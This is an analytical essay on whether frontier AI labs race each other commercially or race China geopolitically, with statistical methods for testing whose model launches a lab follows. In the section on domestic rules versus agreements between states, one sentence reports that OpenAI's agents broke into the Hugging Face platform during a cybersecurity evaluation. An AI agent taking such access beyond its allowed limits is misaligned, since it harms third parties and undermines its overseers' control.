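# How to Tell Commercial from Geopolitical Motives in the Frontier AI Race

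## The two races and what each predicts

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. The best-known American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. People in these companies, and in the governments that watch them, often say that the labs are in a race. They use the word for two contests, which may have different competitors and different goals.

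The commercial race is competition between companies, whatever their nationality, for customers, revenue, capital and staff. The geopolitical race is competition, chiefly between the United States and China, in which the feared loss is national power or security. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is about the geopolitical race, and Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* likens its outlook to that of the space race, with one finish line and one winner. Companies use the same language. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Alexandr Wang, then head of the defence contractor Scale AI, bought a full page of The Washington Post the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration to tell him that America must win "the AI War". Such an appeal is a security framing, which justifies a company's conduct or policy request by the need to stay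 ahead of a foreign adversary. Whether the framing also explains what the labs do is harder to establish.

### Motive, cause and justification

People arguing about the labs tend to confuse motives, causes and justifications. A motive is what a company's decision-makers want or fear. A cause is anything that changes what the company does, such as a late delivery of chips, even if nobody there has it in mind. A justification is the reason the company gives to some audience.

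An episode from 2017 shows the difference between a justification, a motive and a cause. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people at most cognitive tasks), and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, adds that one official later decided it was a sales pitch. Altman's warning was a justification, and the official's conclusion was a guess about his motive. Neither establishes whether China was a cause, which depends on whether OpenAI would have built its models more slowly if nobody there had thought about China.

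An executive may sincerely worry about China and still release the next model on the same day he would have otherwise. Conversely, the geopolitical race can cause a company's conduct without being its motive. A contractor that cares only about revenue will build military AI if the state pays for it, and the state may pay because it fears China. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI urged more spending to counter China.

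A financial interest does not show that a belief is false or insincere. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in 2024, calling for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer reports that the fund now manages over $1.5 billion. He may have believed everything he wrote, but we cannot tell from his conduct, because sincere belief and the prospect of profit would both have led him to act as he did.

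### A definition by counterfactual

Motives are private, and people within a company have different ones, so it is easier to define a lab's motive by its conduct. Would the lab act differently if its Chinese rivals vanished? What if its rivals in its own country did?

One measure of a lab's conduct is the number of months it tests a finished model before releasing it, written as $T(d,c)$, where $d$ is 1 if domestic rivals exist and 0 if they do not, and $c$ is the same for Chinese rivals. We observe $T(1,1)$. Chinese rivals shorten the wait by $T(1,0)-T(1,1)$, and domestic rivals shorten it by $T(0,1)-T(1,1)$. In an invented example, a lab waits 2 months now, but would wait 2.5 months without Chinese rivals and 6 months without domestic ones. Domestic rivalry would then account for far more of the haste, regardless of what the lab's executives say about China.

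If either set of rivals alone is enough to make the lab hurry, the wait could be 2 months in all three worlds with rivals, and both differences would be zero. Competition may still matter, because the lab might wait 8 months in the fourth world, $T(0,0)$, where it has no rivals. The two rivalries can also intensify each other, as when a close Chinese competitor makes American labs more anxious about one another. In that case the effects do not add up, and no percentage split between "commercial" and "geopolitical" means very much.

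A lab's motive may also differ from one decision to the next. It could time its releases in response to domestic rivals and choose its customers with China in mind.

Labs respond to the rivals they think they have. If American executives wrongly believe that Beijing is sprinting toward AGI, the belief can still speed them up. Whether China is racing is therefore a separate question from whether fear of China drives the labs, but people who argue over the race often treat an answer to one as settling the other.

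Nobody can remove a country's AI companies and watch what happens, so researchers have to look for indicators, which are observable facts that are more likely under one motive than under the other. The more likely a fact is under one motive relative to the other, the stronger the evidence it provides. Researchers also have to watch for confounders, which are outside factors that produce the same pattern.

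### Why a rival's nationality does not settle it

The first counterfactual does not fully separate commercial from geopolitical motives. If Chinese rivals vanished, both the threat to American power and a set of low-priced competitors would disappear. A lab that then slowed down might have been worried about either. The test therefore has to vary the rival's nationality independently of what the lab fears losing.

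| | The lab fears losing revenue | The lab fears a loss of national power |
|---|---|---|
| **Domestic rival** | It brings a launch forward because another American lab is winning its business customers | Uncommon between labs, though one may fear that a careless competitor will let its technology reach China |
| **Chinese rival** | It cuts prices because customers are moving to a cheaper Chinese model | It turns away Chinese-owned customers and accepts the lost sales |

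Price cuts are the easiest evidence to misread. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download and run their trained parameters, and American companies use them. Perplexity, a US search company, lets its subscribers choose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding points out in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. An American lab that lowers its prices after a Chinese launch is doing what a company in any other industry would do. The cut may not even be a response to the launch. When the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed the American industry in early 2025 with a cheap and capable model, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk that many commentators had missed a decline in costs that was already under way. With costs falling everywhere, some price cuts will closely follow a Chinese launch by coincidence.

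Two thought experiments help to sort such cases. The first is to suppose that a French company had released the same model at the same price on the same day. If the American lab would still have cut its prices, it was defending revenue. The second is to suppose that none of the lab's customers could use the Chinese model. If the lab would still hurry, it fears something besides lost sales. A lab could also cut prices for geopolitical reasons, selling below cost in countries where it had little hope of profit to keep them from adopting Chinese systems.

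Refusing customers looks like better evidence of a geopolitical motive. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf, said that in September 2025 the company became the only frontier lab to bar companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are headquartered in restricted regions such as China. The ban loses Anthropic sales. But Anthropic also complains that Chinese labs train their own models on its models' outputs, a practice called distillation, so the ban protects its product. Nor does the ban hurt the company with American government buyers. These commercial considerations make the ban weaker evidence of a geopolitical motive than the lost sales alone would suggest, but it is still evidence.

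### Which race is real

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued against the geopolitical reading in The Wire China in 2025. In their view, American companies are racing one another to AGI and using the threat of a Chinese AGI as an excuse. Most of their evidence concerns China, where influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is near, leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and government plans concentrate on spreading AI through the economy. Transformer, whose article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, adds that the AI+ Initiative, China's main blueprint, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The same article notes that Zhipu AI had raised around $2 billion, including its stock-market flotation, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and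 Dung (2026), who share Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's worries, still find in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

This is good evidence against a Chinese state crash programme, but weaker evidence about what drives American labs. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and a company can be a serious rival without a state plan behind it. American executives may also have misread Beijing and acted on that misreading.

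A second line of argument looks at who gains from the arms-race story. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues that the story brings American AI companies government patronage, shields them from regulation and makes them look too strategically important to fail. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, similarly argues that the belief that a country must drop safety rules to stay ahead persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked unfettered AI development to American values and that several senators took up the link. Before the current models existed, companies had also used competition with China as an argument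 against privacy and antitrust bills.

Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, goes further. He calls the claim that regulation would hand victory to China a "fraud", and says his meetings with the companies made it plain that they were racing to beat each other to market. But Axios reports that, according to an aide, companies and investors told Murphy on a visit to Silicon Valley that winning against China was worth any sacrifice. So he heard a security argument and inferred a commercial motive behind it. He may be right, but he is a politician arguing for regulation, and his inference is not a record of what anyone admitted. The whole argument from gain has the same limit. It explains why companies would repeat the China story even if it were false, which is a reason to discount their statements, but not a reason to think that the story is false or that they disbelieve it.

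*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning of those who think the state rivalry is real and decisive, which it calls the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI systems will at some point do most of the work of improving AI. Any lead will then grow, because the better system also makes faster progress. The leader turns its advantage into new weapons, cyber capabilities and missile defences, and can eventually disarm its opponents with little loss to itself. Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of only months could be decisive. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, made a less dramatic version of the case. It warned that the country was not sufficiently prepared for China's progress and recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. Transformer notes that many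 of the commission's members came from the industry.

The fullest recent statement is *2028* (2026), published by Amodei's company, Anthropic. It contrasts a world in which democracies lead by 12 to 24 months with one in which Chinese labs are level or ahead. Its most concrete example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds and combines software vulnerabilities by itself. *2028* argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. The paper also rejects the idea of a finish line and describes a continuing contest for advantage, which differs somewhat from Aschenbrenner's view.

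Ding's reply in ChinAI examines the paper's assumptions, the most important of which concerns speed. Anthropic expects a military to field a new AI capability within weeks. Ding's historical work found that technologies such as electricity changed armies over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He grants that AI which improves itself might be different, but points to OpenAI's experiment in building software without hand-written code, where a small team for a time spent every Friday cleaning up what the AI had produced. He sees some validity in the point about first access, but thinks Chinese law on reporting vulnerabilities is too vague to make it certain. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reject the idea of an AI race outright. Another critique, *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, identifies a premise that usually goes unexamined, that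 China would race whatever the United States did. Without that premise, the case for racing rather than negotiating is much weaker.

These camps disagree mainly about how quickly a small lead grows. Fear of China is a good reason to hurry if a lead of a few months could be decisive, but a poor one if the technology takes decades to change armies and economies. This dispute is about whether the fear is justified, and a lab's leaders could sincerely hold it even if it isn't.

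Anthropic has also used a purely commercial version of the dominance argument. In a pitch deck reported on by TechCrunch and quoted by Amadori and colleagues, it predicted that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for competitors to catch up. The argument for beating China is the same, but about countries instead of companies.

That overlap is one reason to suspect that both races are under way at once. Amodei seems to think so. Quartz reads his January 2026 essay as saying that the prize is so attractive, and its strategic value so obvious, that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down. Keep the Future Human, a critique of the pursuit of AGI, likewise describes companies and states chasing the same technology for different reasons. Anthropic argues that when Chinese labs are close behind, private companies in both countries are likely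 to feel more pressure to release quickly and skimp on safety measures. If so, the geopolitical race affects labs partly by adding to commercial pressure. Ding doubts that a large American lead would make anyone safer, and cites a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which an extra competitor sometimes raises the danger and sometimes lowers it. It is therefore uncertain whether a lab would become more or less careful if its Chinese rivals vanished.

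### What to look for

If both motives may be present, a fact helps tell them apart only if it is more likely under one than the other. The table shows what to expect from each motive, and its last column lists what to expect from either.

| Conduct | Expected if the commercial race drives it | Expected if the geopolitical race drives it | Expected either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release dates** | Launches follow those of whichever rival threatens sales, at home or abroad | Launches follow Chinese advances in capability, even where Chinese models take no customers | Frequent launches; a quick answer to a strong, cheap Chinese model |
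| **Conduct without a Chinese rival** | The same haste in products and markets where no Chinese company competes | Less haste there, and more time for testing | Haste where Chinese companies are strong |
| **Conditions for slowing down** | The lab will slow if its domestic rivals must slow too, whatever China does | The lab will slow only if China does, or if the American lead looks safe | Refusal to slow down alone |
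| **Lobbying** | Requests follow the company's costs, and the security framing comes and goes with them | Requests include measures that cost the lab money, such as stricter security or limits on its customers | Calls for faster data-centre permits, lighter rules and government contracts |
| **Statements to investors** | Growth, margins and named competitors; China is one competitor among several | A readiness to give up revenue for the sake of a national lead | Heavy spending on computing power; warnings about falling behind |

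The last column contains much of the evidence people cite when they argue about the race. Enormous spending on data centres and opposition to state-level AI laws could each come from a company that wants customers or one that wants to beat China. A lab's refusal to slow down unilaterally shows only that it has a rival it takes seriously. Either side can cite these facts, but they don't help determine which motive a lab has.

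A lab that fears Chinese power will want export controls on advanced chips, and so will a lab that wants its Chinese competitors to have less computing power. Supporting the controls costs labs little, since they buy chips and do not sell many. Nvidia, which sells chips, calls the controls misguided. Each company's stated view of the national interest matches its commercial interest, and the commercial motive alone would have been enough to predict both positions.

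The two races differ more sharply in what they predict about domestic rivals. A lab concerned only with American power should not much mind which American lab gets ahead. It should be willing to share security research with the others, and should not cut its testing short because one of them is about to launch. If it does mind, the commercial race is the simplest explanation. But a lab's leaders may instead think that their domestic rivals are reckless and that safety depends on their own company being first. This third motive would have the same visible effect on release dates as commercial rivalry.

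### Domestic rules or an agreement between states

Which remedy could work depends on whether the race is between companies or countries. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, Altman said that the industry might have to pace AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who thinks survival depends on coordinating to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player would be better off if all of them held back, but any player that holds back alone loses.

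If the labs are mainly racing other American companies, American law can reach all of the competitors. A rule requiring every frontier lab in the country to test for six months before release would keep domestic rivals from taking customers from a lab while it tested. If the labs are mainly racing China, they would still fear falling behind under the same rule, and they and their allies in government would fight it or seek exemptions. Only a verifiable agreement with Beijing would address that fear. Rendall and colleagues recommend working on safety both alone and with China, which is sensible if one does not know how much each race drives the labs.

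With both motives at work, domestic rules could slow the labs while the American lead looked comfortable, but would come under strain as it shrank. The rules might work better than this if US labs could coordinate to slow the frontier and still keep their lead. *America First*, an openly speculative essay, suggests they could, because progress in open models elsewhere may depend partly on what American labs do. Anthropic's claim that Chinese labs keep up partly by distilling American models gives this idea some support. If that is right, a slower American frontier would leave Chinese labs less to copy.

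## How to test whose launches a lab follows

Frontier model launches have public dates, so anyone can check whether a lab tends to release models soon after its rivals do. If its launches follow those of other American labs more often than chance would predict, but not those of Chinese labs, domestic rivalry probably affects its timing. But launches are now so frequent that almost any release comes soon after another lab's. Researchers should therefore set their rules, including which models to count, before they look at the dates, because a slightly different list of models can turn a weak pattern into a strong one.

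### Which models count

*Real Option AI* (2025), a theoretical paper on release timing, separates minor patches, such as fine-tuned versions and changes to price or speed, from rarer moves to a new base model. A lab can cut a price within days of a rival's launch but needs months to train a new model, so patches may be better evidence of quick reactions. New base models matter more to anyone worried that labs are skimping on testing. It is best to list the two separately, because patches would outnumber new models on a single list, and some would fall close to a rival's launch by chance.

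Researchers also have to decide when to count two releases as one. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of how well AI models can tell human from machine writing, separately lists two builds of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, dated 10 September and 17 October 2026. It also separates Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen from Gemini 4 Neon, which came out six days later. Separate entries make sense for a study of individual models, but they would inflate a count of competitive moves. One workable rule is to ignore rebuilds under an existing name and to treat all of a lab's launches within two weeks as a single event, dated to the first.

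The choice of labs can by itself determine the result. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied how US bond yields moved around 47 model releases. He included the companies behind the 50 highest-rated models on LMArena, a website where users vote between anonymous answers, but left out Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and Tencent because their releases for English-speaking audiences had been less significant. That exclusion is reasonable in a study of American bonds, but in a test of whose launches American labs follow, it would remove much of the Chinese side and make domestic rivalry look more important than it is.

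A fairer rule applies one threshold to both countries, such as a score within a fixed distance of the best model available on the day of release. It should use the score at release, since later ratings reflect competitors that did not yet exist. Some evidence supports separating frontier launches from others. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) found in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* that the shares most exposed to growth in AI use beat the least exposed by 1.7% in the five days around releases by frontier companies. The response to other companies' releases was weaker.

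### Which date counts

A model can have several release dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recommends recording four: the announcement, the start of hosted access (when customers can use the model on someone else's servers), the publication of the weights, and the day a particular kind of user can run it. DeepSeek published R1's weights on the day it announced the model. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2's largest version 264 days after announcing the model. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and opened hosted access on 16 July 2026, then published the weights on 27 July.

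The eleven days between Kimi K3's two dates are enough to change a result. An American model launched on 29 July would come two days after the release of Kimi K3's weights but thirteen days after the earlier date. A test that looks back one week would count that launch as a reaction only if the researcher used the date of the weights release.

The date hosted access opens is the best default, because from then on a model can take customers from its rivals and outsiders can measure its capabilities. The date the weights are released suits the narrower question of whether American labs respond to models that customers can run themselves. Even then it is approximate, because many people who can download a model may be unable to run it. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. Access to closed models is also sometimes limited at first to a few selected customers. For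 these models, the general release date is the natural choice, and repeating the test with the earlier date shows whether the answer changes.

All launch dates need to be in one time zone. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) puts the launch of Kimi K3 on 17 July because it uses Shanghai time, but it was still 16 July in UTC. Launches on the same day should go in a separate category unless their times are known, because the date alone does not show which lab went first.

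The test also depends on when rivals took notice of a launch. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, points out that DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 but that share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after usage figures and outside analyses had circulated. The market reacted to Kimi K3 almost at once. AI executives presumably read technical reports sooner than fund managers do, but they may not act until customers start asking about the new model. A lab's response to R1 on 28 January would have come eight days after the release but one day after the market panic.

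### What chance alone would produce

For each of the lab's launches, the researcher counts the days since the latest launch by a domestic rival and the days since the latest Chinese launch. The two gaps are not directly comparable if one group launches more often. Suppose the lab's domestic rivals release 24 models a year in total and Chinese labs release 12, all at random times. The latest domestic launch would then be about 15 days old on average, and the latest Chinese one about 30, even if the lab paid no attention to either.

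The next step is to choose an event window, the days around an event in which a reaction counts. Liu, Kang and Yang (2026) used weeks in *Racing to Release*, a study of models that developers had adapted from other models on Hugging Face. They judged single days too sparse and noisy, and months too coarse. Frontier labs launch far less often than Hugging Face's users, so seven days is only a starting point, and the test should be repeated with shorter and longer windows.

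If launches arrive at random at a steady rate of $\lambda$ a year, the probability of at least one in the preceding $w$ days is

$$p = 1-e^{-\lambda w/365}.$$

At the invented rates, the chance of at least one launch in a seven-day window is $1-\exp(-24\times7/365)$, or about 37%, for domestic rivals, about 21% for Chinese ones, and 50% for both groups together. A lab's launch would therefore follow some rival's within a week about half the time by chance, so the timing alone is weak support for a journalist's claim that the lab "answered" a rival.

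What matters is therefore how often it happens. If the lab has 20 launches and each has a 37% chance of a domestic match, the probability of 12 or more matches is

$$P(M\ge 12)=\sum_{k=12}^{20}\binom{20}{k}(0.37)^k(0.63)^{20-k}\approx 0.03.$$

| Illustrative figures for a lab with 20 launches | Domestic rivals | Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|
| Launches a year | 24 | 12 |
| Chance of a launch in the previous seven days | 37% | 21% |
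| Matches expected by chance | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| A surprisingly high count | 12 or more (3% by chance) | 8 or more (4% by chance) |

Twelve domestic matches are about as surprising as eight Chinese ones, despite the higher count. A lab with both results would show signs of following both groups, but no clear preference for either.

A 3% result is also weaker evidence when a researcher tests several labs. If five labs are tested and none of them reacts to anyone, there is still a 14% chance that at least one will reach 12 domestic matches, assuming the labs are independent. Trying several windows and reporting the best one further increases the chance of a false alarm.

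Twenty launches are also too few for the test to reliably detect a moderate habit of timing launches around rivals. Suppose a lab deliberately releases a quarter of its models within a week of a domestic rival and schedules the rest without regard to rivals. Its chance of a match rises from 37% to about 53%, but it will reach 12 matches in 20 launches only about a third of the time. Pooling several labs helps, but less than adding the same number of independent launches would, because one company's launch can produce matches for all the others at once.

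### Shuffling the dates

Labs release more models than they used to, and some seasons are busier than others. If labs all tend to launch in the busy months, matches will be more common even when no lab is reacting to another. In the example, if two-thirds of the domestic rivals' launches and two-thirds of the lab's own fall in the same half of the year, the chance of 12 or more matches rises from 3% to about 5%.

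A way round this is to build the comparison from the real launch dates. The researcher moves each of the lab's launches to a random working day in the same quarter, leaves the rivals' launches where they are, and counts the matches again. After several thousand repetitions, the share of shuffled calendars with at least as many matches as the real one replaces the 3%. Because every quarter keeps its number of launches, a busy autumn alone no longer looks like a reaction to rivals. Björkegren did something similar for bond yields, comparing his results with those from 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates.

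He also used a second shuffle, which may suit this question better. To compare open with closed models, he kept the real release dates and randomly reassigned them to the two groups. Here, the researcher would keep all the rivals' launch dates and randomly relabel them as domestic or Chinese. If the lab follows domestic rivals in particular, the real labels should give a larger difference than most random ones.

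Neither shuffle controls for causes that act within a few weeks, such as a conference. Shuffling within months instead of quarters would control for more of them, but it would leave fewer alternative dates. If the periods were short enough, the test could no longer detect a reaction.

### Models in which one launch triggers another

Counting matches treats a launch six days ago as a full reaction and one eight days ago as nothing. A Hawkes process, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, who introduced it in 1971, avoids this cut-off. As *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) explains, its key property is that one event can make further events more likely for a while. In a version with several streams of events, those in one stream can raise the rate in another. For an American lab the rate of launches at time $t$ could be

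$$r(t)=\mu(t)+\alpha_D\sum_{t_i<t}\beta e^{-\beta(t-t_i)}+\alpha_C\sum_{s_j<t}\beta e^{-\beta(t-s_j)}.$$

Here $\mu(t)$ is the lab's ordinary launch rate, the $t_i$ are the dates of domestic rivals' launches, and the $s_j$ are the dates of Chinese rivals' launches. Each rival launch raises the lab's rate, and the effect fades at a speed set by $\beta$. The test compares $\alpha_D$ and $\alpha_C$, the average number of extra launches that one domestic or one Chinese launch directly triggers. If $\alpha_D$ were 0.1 and domestic rivals launched 24 models a year, they would directly trigger an estimated 2.4 of the lab's launches each year.

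When an American and a Chinese model come out in the same week, simple counting would credit both with the lab's next launch, while the statistical model weighs the two effects against each other. It can also let the ordinary launch rate vary over time, as *Detecting Mutual Excitations in Non-Stationary Hawkes Processes* (2026) does, so that a general rise in launches need not be mistaken for a chain of reactions. But even this small model has several unknowns, which are hard to estimate from only 20 launches.

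More launches would not solve the harder problem, which is that two labs responding to the same hidden signal can look as if one follows the other. *Common Signals, Spurious Cross-Excitation, and Identification in Multivariate Hawkes Processes* (Jung and Lee, 2026) describes a case where two streams of events never affect each other but respond, with different delays, to the same hidden signal. Fitting a Hawkes model to these events still gives estimates of mutual influence that are larger in one direction, and this false asymmetry grows with the strength of the signal. Jung and Lee also prove that a true Hawkes process can have exactly the same average rates and correlations as the hidden-signal process, so a good fit to those features cannot show which process produced the events.

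For AI labs, the hidden signal might be a new generation of chips. If one lab turns chips into finished models a month faster than another, it will seem to lead and the other to follow, even though neither is responding to the other. Patterns in the timing of three events at a time can sometimes distinguish a shared signal from real following, but Jung and Lee found this unreliable when data were limited and the signal was weak. Measuring the signal itself is better. If researchers know when the chips arrived, they can include the deliveries in their statistical model.

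### When rivals avoid each other

All these methods assume that a lab reacts to a rival's launch by launching soon after it. But launches compete for attention, so a lab may prefer a quiet week. Liu and colleagues found that adapted models collected fewer likes when they were released in crowded weeks or longer after the base model. Developers who want recognition therefore have reason both to release quickly and to avoid crowded weeks. A lab that watched its rivals closely and avoided their launch weeks could have fewer matches than expected by chance.

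Economists have studied this problem in film openings. In *Seasonality and Competition in Time*, Einav (2002) pointed out that ticket sales peak at certain times of year partly because more people want to go to the cinema then and partly because studios release their strongest films then, so sales figures alone don't separate the two effects. In *Not All Rivals Look Alike*, Einav (2010) modelled the choice of release date as a game in which distributors move one after another, each with some information that the others lack. He concluded that openings were too clustered around big holiday weekends and that the industry would earn more if distributors moved some openings by a week or two.

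A similar model for AI would give each possible launch week a value that depends on customers' attention, whether the AI system is ready, and the presence of domestic and Chinese competitors. Researchers could then use the weeks labs choose to estimate how much weight they give each kind of competitor. The model could allow for a rival to push a launch either earlier or later.

The main obstacle is that AI labs, unlike film studios, usually do not announce their launch dates in advance. In 1992 Columbia moved *A Few Good Men* from 18 to 11 December, the date Twentieth Century Fox had planned for *Hoffa*. Both films starred Jack Nicholson, and Fox moved *Hoffa* to Christmas Day. Outsiders can see that reaction because the original dates were public. With AI models, they generally see only the final launch date, so one planned schedule with two changes would be better evidence than many launches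 that happened to fall close together.

### Other reasons why launches come close together

**Conferences.** Companies often save models for their own events. Amazon unveiled its Nova family at re:Invent, its annual cloud-computing conference, which it schedules long in advance. The remedy is to repeat the test, excluding launches at scheduled events.

**Holidays.** Several Chinese companies released models around the Lunar New Year in February 2026, when people in China spend more time online. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as implicit coordination, with each lab expecting the others to launch in the same period. American labs also released models then. Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro three days after Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and two days after Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a simple count would record Google as following both a Chinese and an American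 lab. Excluding every launch near the holiday would remove such coincidences, but it would also remove real competition if labs choose the season because their rivals will be launching then.

A chip shipment that reaches several labs together can make their models ready at about the same time. Fundraising can also bring launches together, since a new model helps a company raise money and several companies may want to do so while markets are strong. Taboga notes that in the days after Kimi K3 came out, there were reports that Moonshot was seeking a Hong Kong stock-market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion. Those reports don't show that the listing set the launch date, but a researcher would want to know when Moonshot began preparing for the listing.

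**Launches fixed months ahead.** A lab cannot train a frontier model in a week. To respond to an event that quickly, it can only bring forward a model that is nearly ready, shorten the final tests, or release a model it has been holding back. Some commentators think that American labs keep finished models in reserve for this purpose. Taboga says that the quick American releases after Kimi K3 fit this idea, but that no public evidence confirms it. Without such a reserve, a test with a seven-day window can detect only changes to the last stage of a project. It would miss any influence that rivalry had on the decision to start training a year earlier.

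**Leaks.** A lab that learns of a rival's plans can launch first. Björkegren notes that on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, the price of a bet on the week in which OpenAI would release GPT-5 began to rise four days before the launch. *Real Option AI* predicts that a lab will publish fewer performance and safety results just before a major release, which would give rivals another clue. A competitor with contacts in the industry can probably learn of a launch without either clue.

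Counting rival launches in the seven days before and after the lab's launch helps with several of these problems. If a conference or holiday explains the timing, the two counts should be roughly equal. If the lab reacts to launches once they are public, more rival launches should come before its own. More rival launches afterward could mean that the lab acts on leaks, but could equally mean that rivals are following the lab, and the dates alone will not show which.

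### The precedent of arms-race research

Political scientists once faced much the same question about military budgets. Governments said that they were arming because a foreign rival was, and sceptics suspected domestic causes. In the 1930s Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist, had put the first view into two equations. If $x$ and $y$ are the military spending of two sides, then

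$$\frac{dx}{dt}=ky-ax+g,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=lx-by+h.$$

The terms $ky$ and $lx$ are each side's reaction to the other, $ax$ and $by$ are the restraint each side faces from the cost of its own arms, and $g$ and $h$ are standing grievances or ambitions. Spending spirals upwards if the reactions are strong enough compared with the restraint ($kl>ab$), and settles at a stable level if they are weaker.

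Richardson tried this on the years from 1909 to 1913, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He assumed that both sides had the same coefficients, which allowed him to add the equations together:

$$\frac{d(x+y)}{dt}=(k-a)(x+y)+g+h.$$

The yearly increases in total spending should then form a straight line when plotted against the total, and they did so almost perfectly. But there were only four increases, and the line does not show that either alliance was reacting to the other. The total would have followed the same line if each alliance had ignored the other and raised its own budget every year by a fixed amount ($g$ for one, $h$ for the other) plus a fixed share, $k-a$, of its current size.

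In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers tested whether rivalry or domestic causes drove military spending, mostly using annual budgets from the Cold War. They checked whether a country's spending followed its rival's after accounting for its own past spending, economy and elections. Domestic causes often explained spending better. Hans Rattinger (1975) found that bureaucratic momentum explained NATO and Warsaw Pact budgets better than reaction to the other alliance. Miroslav Nincic and Thomas Cusack (1979) linked American military spending to the government's wish to support the economy and to the timing of presidential elections. Charles Ostrom (1977) compared an arms-race model with one based on budget-making inside the US government and found neither clearly better. Stephen Majeski and David Jones (1981) examined several supposed arms races and found that in many of them, each country's past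 spending did little to predict its rival's.

These results were inconclusive, partly because military budgets change slowly. Last year's budget predicts this year's so well that little variation is left for a rival or an election to explain. A study of the United States and the Soviet Union from the end of the Korean War to the early 1980s also had only about 30 annual observations, so a modest change in the model could reverse its conclusion. The momentum in spending was also hard to interpret, because a bureaucracy that keeps buying missiles out of habit may have formed that habit in response to the other side.

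John Williams and Michael McGinnis raised a further difficulty in 1988. They argued that governments with good intelligence would predict each other's budgets and adjust at once, so a study that looked for a delayed response could find none even in an intense arms race. The same problem would arise with AI labs that hear about each other's launches beforehand.

Researchers could not even be sure how much the Soviet Union was spending. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the military share of Soviet output from 6–8% to 11–13%, mainly because it had misjudged Soviet prices, not because Soviet forces had grown. Ostrom and Robin Marra used American estimates of Soviet spending in a 1986 study and found that US budgets did respond to them, along with domestic pressures. This gave them data on what one side believed about the other, which most tests of a reaction lack. The equivalent for AI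 would be labs' forecasts of when their rivals will launch, which companies seldom publish.

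## Whose launches the leading labs followed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have taken turns leading the American industry. Axios' April 2026 article *AI's endless game of thrones* reports that OpenAI looked unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, but Google then won some of OpenAI's consumer market, and by spring Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue from businesses. The article mentions no Chinese company.

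Test results show a similar pattern. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7. An American lab still held the record in September 2026, when Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167.

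Labs no longer keep the lead for long. GPT-4 led for about a year, but The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Some of these leads are too narrow to mean much. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, but Epoch's own table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.3 to 161.0.

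A lab that wants first place therefore has to beat another American lab, so it has good reason to watch domestic launches. But the record is weak evidence of how much the leaders fear a competitor several months behind. An executive worried about national power would care how far behind the best Chinese model is, even if that model never came first.

### The launch dates

The table lists main models from the three American labs and from DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). Numbers in brackets are days of the month. Most dates up to June 2026 come from Epoch. Later dates come mainly from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), press reports and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on company announcements.

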